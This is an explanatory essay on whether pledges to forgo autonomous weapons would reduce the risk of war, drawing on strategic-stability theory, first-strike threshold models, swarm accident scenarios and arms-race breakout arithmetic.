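# Would pledges not to develop autonomous weapons make war less likely?

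## What strategic stability means, and what a pledge on autonomous weapons promises

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In July 2015, a group of AI experts and roboticists published an open letter that called for a ban on such weapons and compared their potential to that of gunpowder and nuclear arms. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, Anews reported that governments had given their experts two more years without deciding whether any new rules will be binding.

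Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about law and ethics, including whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, who is responsible when it can't, and whether an algorithm should decide to kill anyone at all. Whether a pledge not to develop these weapons would make war less likely is a separate question, because a ban could be ethically right and still not reduce the risk of war. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, found that researchers had given this question comparatively little systematic attention. The concepts used to analyze it come from the Cold War.

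### Strategic stability and its three parts

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to attack first or to race for arms, so that war would come only by deliberate choice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) uses a similar definition, but no definition has won general agreement. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) reports three uses of the term noticed by Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator. Some people mean that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. Others mean that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and others that the world is peaceful and harmonious. Because the widest use makes "stability" a synonym for peace, it cannot help explain what produces peace. The narrow use lets us ask whether a particular weapon makes war more likely. It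 is usually divided into first-strike stability, crisis stability and arms-race stability, as in *Strategic Stability* (Karpavičiūtė 2019).

One Cold War invention shows all of them: the missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

*First-strike stability* means that neither side could gain enough from a surprise attack on the other's forces to make it attractive. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. An attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 50 and has none left, while the victim still has 50. If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can hit all 100 silos with the 200 warheads on 20 missiles. It destroys 1,000 warheads and keeps 80 missiles in reserve. The incentive to strike first has grown, even though neither government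 has become more hostile. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin explain in their chapter of Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016) that, as a general rule, each extra warhead makes a missile a more tempting target, because an attacker can destroy more warheads than it uses.

The real numbers were not far from the toy ones. By 1980 the Soviet Union had 308 of its largest missile, the SS-18, with ten warheads apiece. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010), Western strategists thought this force could send two warheads at every American silo, destroy 65 to 80 per cent of them, and have more than 1,000 warheads left over. The Pentagon's own estimate in 1985 was more than 80 per cent, a figure cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress. (Both figures assume that a vast attack which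 nobody had ever rehearsed would go to plan, and the agency recorded a good deal of controversy about that.)

Such an attack was unattractive because both sides had *second-strike capability*, meaning forces that could survive an attack and still retaliate. The Soviet Union could not find the American missile submarines at sea, so it would have faced ruin even if it had destroyed the silos. Retaliation also requires that the chain of command survive and that the weapons can reach their targets. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the theory, writes in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that the United States kept some bombers in the air at all times and gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive. He recalls the defence secretary Robert McNamara telling puzzled senators that he was pleased the Soviets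 were making their own forces invulnerable, because they could not consider attacking unless they believed themselves vulnerable to attack.

*Crisis stability* means that a crisis gives neither side a reason to attack quickly, before its leaders have checked their information and weighed their options. Silos full of warheads weaken this kind of stability too. Enemy warheads would arrive 10 to 30 minutes after launch, and a leader who expected to lose hundreds of missiles in that time would feel pressed to fire them on a radar warning alone. The rival's leaders would know that, which would make them more nervous. American and Soviet experts generally treated crisis stability and first-strike stability as the same thing, according to CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. Acton disagrees, and he seems to be right. First-strike stability is necessary for a stable crisis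 but not sufficient, because leaders also act on fear, bad advice and misread signals. Cold War modellers left out those factors largely because nobody could quantify them, but with autonomous weapons they may matter more than the factors that can be quantified.

*Arms-race stability* means that one side's new weapons do not set off a series of deployments in response. The United States began deploying three-warhead missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. But between 1975 and 1980, the number of warheads on American land-based missiles stayed at about 2,200 while the Soviet number more than doubled, to 5,630. As the former defence secretary Harold Brown put it, "When we build, they build; when we stop building, they build." This case counts against the expectation that restraint on one side will bring restraint on the other.

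Acton argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears an attack on its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more of them over years. Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer.

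### Pre-emptive attack and preventive war

A pre-emptive attack is a strike by a state that expects to be struck very soon. Soviet war planning in the 1960s, for example, depended entirely on striking just before an American attack. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In November 1950, for example, the CIA warned that the Soviets might deliberately provoke a war when their relative strength peaked, which it expected to happen around 1952. Writers, including Horowitz, often use the two terms interchangeably, but the remedies differ. Time to think and forces that can survive an attack make a state less tempted to pre-empt. They do much less to reassure a state that fears its rival will be stronger in five years, and a pledge could make that fear worse if the state suspects its rival of secretly breaking it.

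Critics of strategic stability have long complained that countries seldom attack each other out of misunderstanding, and Acton agrees that the main causes of war are political. He claims only that once relations have broken down for some other reason, neither side should feel pressure to use nuclear weapons for fear that the other will use them first. A pledge that improves stability therefore removes one cause of war but not the others.

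Governments do not always want stability. Gavin (2026) recounts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that in 1961 Schelling himself advised President Kennedy that nuclear weapons could serve in the Berlin crisis as demonstrations of resolve, chosen for the risk they conveyed rather than the targets they destroyed. A state that relies on frightening its rivals may reject a pledge because it would increase stability.

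### From nuclear forces to conventional ones

Schelling and his colleagues developed this theory for nuclear weapons, and autonomous weapons are mostly conventional. But conventional weapons can threaten nuclear ones, and in those cases the original theory applies unchanged. For example, Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, imagine AI-run surveillance combining with swarms of stealthy long-range drones to put even submarines and mobile missiles at some additional risk.

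In other cases analysts reason by analogy, treating a clash between armies or drone fleets as if it followed nuclear logic. The analogy has a respectable precedent in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, whose parties committed to eliminating the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. But it assumes that whoever destroys the other's forces first keeps the advantage, which has yet to be shown for autonomous weapons. It also assumes that the threat of retaliation deters attack. A few surviving nuclear missiles can destroy cities but a few surviving drones cannot, so in a conventional war the question is whether enough forces would survive to deny the attacker a victory.

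The classic theory also assumes two rivals, each making rational calculations. Trinkunas and Lin think new technologies weaken both assumptions, since these technologies spread to more states and affect leaders' psychology in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer add that armed groups might be able to build crude autonomous weapons with technology that already existed in 2017. A pledge between two great powers would not cover those groups.

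### Where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins

The definition at the head of this section is essentially the one the Pentagon adopted in 2012 and, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), kept when it revised its directive in January 2023. Governments have not agreed on a definition in any international forum, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon's definition depends on what a weapon does, not on its appearance or software. A drone is not autonomous if its operator picks the target by remote control, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where.

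Altmann and Sauer distinguish autonomous weapons from *automatic* ones, which repeat programmed actions within tight limits and in a predictable setting, but they admit that there is a large grey area between the two. For example, crews can let the guns and interceptors that protect ships and bases from missiles and mortar shells fire on their own, because a human may not have time to react. Most people are content to call these weapons automatic, since they shoot at objects in a small patch of sky. But some advanced systems can also fire back at the place the shells came from, where there may be people, so they are no longer purely defensive.

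Taranis, an experimental British combat drone, is hard to classify for a different reason. The Ministry of Defence called it "fully autonomous" but also said that its weapons would always be under human control. Both statements can be true if only the flying is autonomous. The X-47B, a similar American drone, took off from an aircraft carrier, landed on it and refuelled in the air by itself, none of which involves choosing whom to attack. But an aircraft that can do all this already has much of what an autonomous weapon needs, and an outside observer would struggle to tell how much remains to be developed.

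Sometimes the autonomy is in the targeting software rather than the weapon it directs. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, whatever delivers the explosive. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If an officer has ten seconds to approve a target that software has chosen, the system is not autonomous by the usual definition, though it is hard to say what the officer has added.

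So two governments could sign the same pledge and mean different weapons. A government could also change its own definition later. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap in American policy.

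### What a pledge can promise

A restraint pledge is a promise not to develop, deploy or use a weapon. Pledges differ in who makes them, what they give up, whether the other side gives up the same, and whether anyone can check that the pledge is kept.

The reach of a pledge depends on who makes it. A company can bind only its own engineers and sales staff. Altmann and Sauer point out that the relevant research is spread over countless university laboratories and commercial firms, so a government that one supplier turns away can try another. A state can bind its armed forces, but perhaps not everyone who fights for it. The Pentagon's directive, for instance, does not apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in using armed drones. A group of states can bind all its members, but this helps only if the states that fear one another are in the group.

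**What a pledge covers.** The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists design, development, testing, fielding and employment as separate activities, and a pledge could prohibit any of them. The choice largely determines how quickly a state could achieve *breakout*, which means abandoning the pledge, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. Breakout takes longest if the pledge covers research, but such a pledge is barely workable for AI, a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy and the armed forces. For example, the optical sensors that guide self-driving cars are just as useful in military drones. If the pledge covers only deployment, a state can keep finished prototypes in storage. If it covers only use, a state can keep its whole arsenal and change its mind in an afternoon, so a rival's planners have to prepare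 as though there were no pledge.

In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber warfare. He then conceded that the US might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to delegate such decisions to machines. A one-sided promise like this lasts only until a rival that has promised nothing gives the country a strong enough reason to drop it.

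One-sided restraint can still make sense. In 1993 the United States and Russia agreed to ban land-based missiles with several warheads, but the treaty never came into force. In 2010 the United States decided on its own to reduce its silo missiles to one warhead each, while Russia kept about 1,100 warheads on 331 missiles. By the arithmetic above, this made American silos less attractive targets whatever Russia did. Such restraint is also reversible. The United States now has 400 silo missiles with one warhead each. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* (2026) reported that the Air Force said it was ready to load more after New START, the last treaty limiting both arsenals, expired.

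A pledge on autonomous weapons is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which are large and stay in one place. Altmann and Sauer stress that autonomy comes down to software. The same drone might need an operator's approval to attack one day and not the next, with no visible change.

States' pledges so far have mostly concerned how they use AI. In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which Horowitz counts as a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of accidental war without limiting arsenals. None of these pledges forbids anyone to build an autonomous conventional weapon, and outsiders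 have no good way to check whether states keep them. A firm's refusal of military contracts is also a pledge, as would be an agreement between two great powers to ban a class of drone and let inspectors read the code. There is no reason to expect such different pledges to have the same effect on the risk of war.

There are four positions on how pledges would affect the risk of war. Some argue that mutual pledges would make war less likely by preventing an arms race and keeping crisis decisions at human speed. Others argue that pledges could make war more likely by weakening the states that keep them and tempting others to attack. Sceptics hold that a pledge nobody can check changes little, since no government would stake its security on it. A fourth group would not restrict development, but would limit how armed forces use autonomous weapons, keep nuclear decisions under human control, and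 agree on procedures for accidents.

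## The case that mutual pledges would make war less likely

Two governments can end up in a war neither wanted because each feared the other was about to attack. Supporters of a mutual pledge think autonomous weapons would make this kind of war more likely, since a government that hesitated for a few seconds could lose its forces. If every side gave up the weapons, it would be safer for each to wait. Thomas Schelling worked out the general logic in the 1950s, and Altmann and Sauer made a similar case about autonomous weapons in 2017.

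### The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could drive two rational opponents to war. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather slip away, and Schelling would rather let him. But the burglar may expect Schelling to shoot, or may think that Schelling expects *him* to shoot, and either of them may then fire in self-defence. Two business partners are in the same position if each could run off with the firm's money and each suspects the other of considering it.

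Whether a government acts on such a fear depends on how much it would lose if it waited and the rival attacked. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to the government, striking first *a*, and being struck first *b*. It prefers peace to even a successful attack, so *a* is less than 1, and it prefers striking to being struck, so *b* is less than *a*. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival is about to attack.

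If the government strikes, it gets *a*. (This is a simplification, because it gives striking the same value whether or not the rival also meant to strike.) If it waits, it gets 1 when no attack comes and *b* when one does, which averages out at 1 − *p*(1 − *b*). Striking therefore looks better when *a* is greater than 1 − *p*(1 − *b*), which is the same as saying:

*p* > (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

Daniel Ellsberg derived this threshold as an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applied it to a Soviet decision to launch a nuclear attack, made the same simplification, and called the threshold the "critical risk". Ellsberg wanted analysts to judge new weapons partly by their effect on it. His example was a plan to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles at fixed sites in Europe.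 A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground, so they would hardly reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging, which lowers *b* for the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would then need less evidence of a coming American attack before they decided to strike. A country can therefore make an attack on itself more likely by adding to its forces.

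The same reasoning applies to swarms, which are large groups of drones that coordinate their own movements and attacks. If two rivals both have them, a surprise attack might destroy most of the victim's forces. If both keep a pledge not to have them, a surprise attack achieves less and the victim keeps more to fight back with. Some illustrative values:

| | Striking first (*a*) | Being struck first (*b*) | Threshold |
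|---|---|---|---|
| Both have swarms | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Both keep a pledge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.83 |

A government that thinks an attack is as likely as not would strike in the first case and wait in the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Lowering *a* to 0.5 would alone raise the threshold to 0.56, and raising *b* to 0.4 would alone raise it to 0.67. The calculation assumes that striking is worth *a* even if both sides attack at once, but it should then be worth less because neither side achieves surprise. If it is instead worth the midpoint between *a* and *b*, the thresholds become 0.62 and 0.91, so the pledge makes a smaller but still large difference.

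A pledge should also lower *p*, each government's estimate of the danger. When both thresholds rise, each government has less reason to think that the other will strike out of fear. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both sides' thresholds were low.

None of this helps with a government that prefers a successful attack to peace. For that government, *a* is above 1, and it attacks regardless of what it expects its rival to do.

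### How small fears grow

Even 0.44 may seem a safe threshold, since a government would have to think an attack almost as likely as not. Schelling's mathematics partly supports this doubt. In his first model, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player has some chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and both know the figures. If that chance is 0.2 for each, both hold back, and the only remaining danger is a mistaken or irrational attack. If it rises above 0.5 for either player, both attack immediately. The model has no intermediate outcome. Suspicions about the other side's suspicions add no further danger, as long as both players calculate correctly and know each other's odds.

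He found that fear does build up once warning is imperfect. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with the same equipment it can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of attack will tell its crews to react to weaker evidence. That makes a mistaken attack on the rival more likely, so the rival has reason to do the same. Both governments are behaving rationally, yet they end up in more danger than if they had agreed to wait for stronger evidence. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated.

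An agreement to be slower to attack is hard to enforce, because neither side can see how long the other will wait to be sure. Schelling suggested that rivals instead change things they can see, for instance by building forces that are plainly incapable of a surprise attack. A government might gain by limiting itself, because a rival that does not fear being surprised has less reason to shoot first. He compared this to buying a business partner a padlock for the safe when the partner cannot afford one, since only then can the two do business. Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, describes measures against surprise attack as part of a country's military policy, "not a renunciation of it". The case for a pledge on autonomous weapons is similar, since it asks governments to give up a capability for their own security. Sceptics will reply that a rival cannot see a swarm's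 readiness to attack either.

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) gives a second reason not to be reassured by 0.44. It models two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and attack. If both knew everything, peace could last whenever neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. If their private information about the value of peace differs even slightly, the condition is stricter. When the groups are equally strong, a side must lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than it saves by attacking an aggressive one. In the notation used above, 1 − *a* must be greater than *a* − *b*, which is true only when the threshold is above one half.

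With swarms, the loss is 0.4 and the saving 0.5, so peace breaks down. With the pledge, the loss is 0.5 and the saving 0.1, so peace lasts. A leader who has no idea what the rival will do, and so puts the chance of an attack at one half, will attack if the threshold is below one half. The rival knows this, which gives the rival a reason to attack too.

In the same model, giving up a weapon can also weaken deterrence, because a weapon that makes war worse for everyone reduces the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that weapons tend to cause war when they hurt the side that is hit first much more than the side that attacks, as with semi-automatic guns, and tend to prevent it when they are so destructive that it hardly matters who fires first, as with nuclear warheads. The case for a mutual pledge depends on autonomous weapons being more like the guns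 than the warheads.

### What autonomous weapons would change

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. They imagine two hostile swarms operating close together during a severe political crisis. In their earlier essay *Speed kills!*, they estimated that one swarm could destroy the other within seconds, the flight time of its missiles, so the software would have to use its weapons or lose them. It might mistake sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden turn by the other swarm, and fire back at an attack that had never started. Schelling's radar crew faces the same risk of acting on a false alarm, but with swarms nobody would have time to check. Cold War officers on both sides did have time, and they recognised several false alarms.

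Two swarms could also interact in ways that neither side had foreseen, because an army cannot test its swarm against the enemy's. Altmann and Sauer point to similar interactions between commercial algorithms. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. One of the sellers noticed and stepped in before anyone bought the book. In the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which high-speed automated trading played an essential part, automatic circuit breakers suspended trading and stopped the fall. No authority can impose such rules on two states in a crisis, as a stock exchange can on everyone who trades there. The comparison is only suggestive, because the booksellers evidently set no ceiling on their prices, whereas an army could limit how far its swarm may go without permission. But that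 limit would slow the swarm, and speed is the main reason for having one.

Besides these unintended wars, Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to make deliberate attacks more attractive, for a combination of reasons. An attacker that sends no soldiers risks no casualties, which makes war politically easier, especially in democracies. The weapons can also be cheap. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, small enough for fighter jets to release in flight, and planned to 3D-print later versions in large batches. A swarm is hard to stop because it can attack from many directions at once. Each small drone could carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to kill a political leader or disable a sensitive piece of equipment.

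All this raises *a*, and if *a* rises above 1, fear is no longer necessary for a government to attack. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) supports the idea that low costs and surprise are dangerous together. In its bargaining model, one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict costs little and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, a more aggressive rival makes the other side back down. Altmann and Sauer do not claim that low cost alone makes a weapon more likely to be used. They accept that swarms need not cause escalation when only one side has them, since the danger comes from two fast systems facing each other.

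The threat extends to nuclear forces. Swarms could attack missile launchers and command systems, or fragile parts such as antennas and air intakes. An unarmed underwater drone could endanger a missile submarine by finding it and following it until a weapon arrived to sink it. Altmann and Sauer concede that an attacker might have little confidence in such a strike, but they argue that the mere possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous.

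Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would work. A mobile launcher can move between the moment a drone spots it and the moment a missile lands, and watching enough of the ocean would take advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. However, leaders decide whether to strike first based on what they believe, and they may overestimate the danger. Horowitz also describes how a fast conventional war could put pressure on nuclear forces even if nobody attacked them, because a government that feared losing before it could reach a considered decision might plan to launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to be the most willing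 to accept risky automation, so the most vulnerable states may also end up with the least reliable systems.

Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race, because autonomous weapons are far easier to copy than nuclear ones. A nuclear programme needs uranium, centrifuges and a determined state. A rival can copy the software for autonomy or steal it over a network, and anyone can buy much of the hardware. The price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Between 2001 and 2016 the number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten, and any country able to develop such drones could probably give them some autonomy.

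One argument for mutual pledges, aimed at the leading powers, is that a state that deploys autonomous weapons first gets an advantage for a few years, then faces the same weapons in the hands of its rivals and perhaps of terrorist groups.

### Would armed forces field weapons they cannot control?

One objection is that a pledge would add little, because no sensible general wants a weapon that might start a war by itself. Horowitz makes this argument about nuclear forces, on the grounds that militaries want systems that work, test them before use, and dislike handing over control, especially of weapons that can destroy cities. The difficulty of proving that AI is reliable has been a key obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. The argument has some force for conventional weapons too. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that an autonomous system could attack its own side's forces faster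 than anyone could intervene, and that this gives commanders a reason to keep a human involved in decisions.

Supporters of mutual pledges argue that competition for speed will push armed forces to remove human operators. A remotely controlled drone loses time while signals travel back and forth and the operator decides. This delay matters little if the enemy's drones have it too, but if they decide for themselves, the slower side may lose. A commander who would prefer both sides to keep their operators may therefore remove his own as soon as he suspects that the enemy has done so. Robert Work conceded in 2016 that a competitor might force the United States to do the same, and Altmann and Sauer report that he also expected the race for speed to end in machines with the authority to kill.

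Armed forces have also trusted automated systems too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft, an error that Horowitz attributes to false confidence that the system could tell friend from foe. He expects the danger to be greatest when enthusiasm for an algorithm leads armed forces to deploy it before researchers have solved its safety problems.

The reply seems stronger than the objection for conventional drones, and weaker for nuclear weapons. Generals are right to be cautious, but keeping a weapon under control keeps it effective only as long as the enemy is equally slow. Caution may well prevail in peacetime, when no rival is known to have removed its operators, but it probably will not in a war or among states that already feel vulnerable. The pledge has to be mutual to remove a cautious army's reason for abandoning its caution. A one-sided pledge does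 not do that, and could even tempt the other side.

### A ban on deployment and use

Altmann and Sauer recommend a legally binding, multilateral ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons, rather than a pledge not to develop them. They considered a moratorium on development and deployment, which would allow time to study the risks, but rejected it as unlikely and unwise. The technology has so many civilian uses that a state could easily break such an agreement. They also did not want to restrict the technology itself, since that would be futile and would sacrifice benefits such as self-driving cars. Their model was the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which protects soldiers' eyes without restricting other uses of lasers. In a note, they add that there are valid arguments for extending the ban to development and testing, but they do not give them.

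Altmann and Sauer also considered alternatives to a complete ban. A voluntary code of conduct might make armed forces review their weapons more carefully under the laws of war, but it would do nothing for strategic stability. The leading powers could agree to keep their swarms apart and never aim them at nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer doubted that any capable state would accept this, because it would lose too much military capability. That objection applies even more strongly to a complete ban, under which the same states would lose more. Altmann and Sauer's best answer is probably that a ban also deals with the ethical and legal objections to autonomous weapons, and so has support that a narrow bargain between great powers would lack.

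A ban may also be no harder to break than a moratorium. Altmann and Sauer admit that compliance with either would be difficult to check, but they hope a ban would offer enough advantages to persuade governments to spend money on solving the problem. They also wanted governments to act quickly because, by their account, autonomous weapons were not yet operational in 2017 and there was no clear division between states that had them and states that did not. A ban becomes harder to negotiate once some armies depend on the weapons, because those armies would have to give them up.

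The longer breakout would take, the more a ban of this kind would reduce the fear of attack. If turning stored prototypes into a working force took a year of production and training, each government would face a rival without swarms in a crisis lasting a few weeks, and its threshold would stay near the 0.83 in the example. If the same drones were already in service under human control, and a software change could make them autonomous overnight, a worried government would plan for swarms. Its threshold would fall back towards 0.44, even if both sides had kept their word until then.

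## The case that pledges could make war more likely

A government may attack out of fear, but it may also attack because it expects to win and gain from victory. A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons can encourage an attack for gain. If only one side keeps the pledge, that side may become an easy target. Even if both sides keep it in peacetime, they may race to rearm when a crisis begins. Economists who modelled nuclear arms races in the 1970s and 1980s found that disarmament could lead to war even when two rivals disarmed together.

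### When only one side gives up the weapons

Suppose one state renounces autonomous weapons while its rival builds them. The earlier example put the value of peace at 1 and compared it with *a*, the value of striking first, and *b*, the value of being struck first. For the state that renounces the weapons, striking first is worth little, say 0.3, because it has no swarm to strike with. Being struck is worth almost nothing, say 0.05. Its rival can strike to good effect, so the rival's *a* is 0.75, and its *b* is 0.5 because any blow it suffered would be a weak one. These numbers are as arbitrary as the earlier ones. Each side's threshold, the chance of an enemy attack above which it would rather strike first, follows from them:

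| | Striking first (*a*) | Being struck first (*b*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have swarms: either state | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| One-sided pledge: the state that keeps it | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| One-sided pledge: its armed rival | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both keep a pledge: either state | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.83 |

So far the example favours one-sided restraint. Both thresholds are above 0.44, so each government would need more evidence of a coming attack than if both had swarms. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, peace between equals lasted only if the threshold was above one half. The corresponding rule for unequal rivals, which game theorists call risk dominance, is that the two thresholds must add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.24 for the unequal pair, but only 0.89 when both rivals have swarms. This fits Altmann and Sauer's concession that swarms need not cause escalation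 when only one side has them.

The danger comes from the rise in the rival's *a* from 0.6 to 0.75. If *a* exceeds 1, deterrence fails because the rival will attack even if it does not fear being attacked. Since the scale fixes peace at 1, *a* also rises when a government becomes less satisfied with peace. The armed rival in the table would attack if the value it places on the status quo fell by more than a quarter. If both sides had swarms, that value would have to fall by more than 40 per cent. A territorial dispute might therefore be enough to cause an attack when only the rival has swarms, but not when both sides have them.

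*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models a contest between a "security seeker", which places no value on new territory, and a "greedy" state, which does. In each period, both decide whether to build a unit of arms, and then whether to attack. If the security seeker always armed, the greedy state would gain nothing by building, but if the greedy state never built, the security seeker would stop arming to save money. So each builds some of the time, unpredictably. The race ends peacefully if only the security seeker arms in a given period, but if only the greedy state does, it attacks or extorts what it wants by threatening to.

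Fearon's results suggest that war would not be very likely in such a contest, but this is largely because the security seeker can arm, and usually does if arming is cheap. If the security seeker makes a one-sided pledge, it promises never to arm, which removes the main thing that discourages the greedy state from building weapons.

The temptation may be greatest where the state that made the pledge has promised to defend an ally. Its nuclear forces protect its own territory with or without autonomous weapons, but they protect a distant ally less surely. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* gives the classic example of West Berlin in 1961, when much larger Warsaw Pact forces surrounded the city. Schelling assumed that an early American threat of all-out nuclear attack was not credible enough to protect it. If the nuclear threat is doubtful, the local balance of conventional forces matters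 more, and a one-sided pledge on autonomous weapons would change that balance.

Robert Work doubted in 2016 that American restraint could last against a less scrupulous competitor, and he said that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" how it would compete with one. If his doubt was right, a one-sided pledge is temporary and the rival knows it. Once the pledging state builds swarms, the rival will be back in the first row of the table, where being struck first is worth only 0.1. If *q* is the chance that it will then be struck first, waiting is worth 1 − 0.9*q* and attacking now is worth 0.75, so the rival does better to attack now if *q* is above about 0.28. (Waiting and then striking first is worth 0.6, which is also less than 0.75.) A temporary pledge can therefore give the rival a motive for preventive war that a pledge nobody expected to end would not.

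This argument depends on swarms giving their owner a large advantage. A state with strong ordinary forces and good air defences might lose little by renouncing them. Its rival's *a* would then stay near 0.5, the value under a mutual pledge. The case against one-sided restraint is therefore strongest for states that are already weak, or that defend weak allies, and whose neighbours want something from them.

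### The race to rearm

A mutual pledge avoids these dangers while both sides keep it. In a crisis, though, each side has to ask whether the other will still keep it. Schelling's work on mutual fear supports the case for pledges, but he also forcefully criticized the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that hardly any supporter of abolition had explained why a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than one with a few. He observed that the world had none in 1939, and that governments invented, built and used them before the war was over.

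He thought asking whether a country "has" a weapon was misleading. Switzerland, he wrote, did not really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. For nuclear weapons, the useful answer would be a schedule of how many a government could produce, and how soon. The United States needed about five years to make its first two. India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

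Schelling did not expect inspectors to stop governments from hiding bomb material, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. A responsible government would keep some in reserve, if only because it had to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same. When a major war seemed close, all of them would rush to rebuild their nuclear weapons. The first to succeed might bomb its enemies' laboratories and stores while demanding surrender, or threaten to bomb them unless they let its inspectors in to find and remove everything dangerous. Each of these acts would be in self-defence, and Schelling concluded that "the urge to preempt would dominate."

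A secret lead pays when a cheat can rearm faster than its victim can detect the cheating and respond. Let *R* be the time the cheat needs to rearm, *D* the time before the victim notices, and *S* the time the victim then needs to build a matching force. The cheat's lead begins at *R* and ends at *D* + *S*. There is a lead only if

*R* < *D* + *S*

and it lasts for *D* + *S* − *R*. For example, suppose that each side needs six months to build a swarm and that the victim notices after four. The cheat's swarm is ready in month six and the victim's in month ten, so the lead lasts four months. When both build equally fast, the lead is always as long as the delay in detection.

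Building time still matters because a slow build gives warning. In this example, the victim learns of the swarm two months before the lead begins, and can use that time to call on allies, disperse its forces or bomb the factory. If each side could build a swarm in one month, the lead would still last four months, but the victim would not know about it for the first three. If the drones were already in service under human control, the victim might notice only when the attack came, since Altmann and Sauer point out that a state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection.

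A lead must also be large enough to win with. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. Suppose both have *n* units and one side builds one more while the other does not. The attack fails if *n* + 1 is less than *m* times *n*, which is true when

*n* > 1 / (*m* − 1)

If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, each side is safe with one unit. If it needs twice the strength, each side must have two units. At 1.5 times, each must have three, and at 1.1 times, eleven. Fearon found that the safe level rises when the technology favours the attacker and when each side is worse at seeing what the other builds. If a cheat could add three units instead of one before anyone noticed, the safe level at 1.5 times would rise from three to seven.

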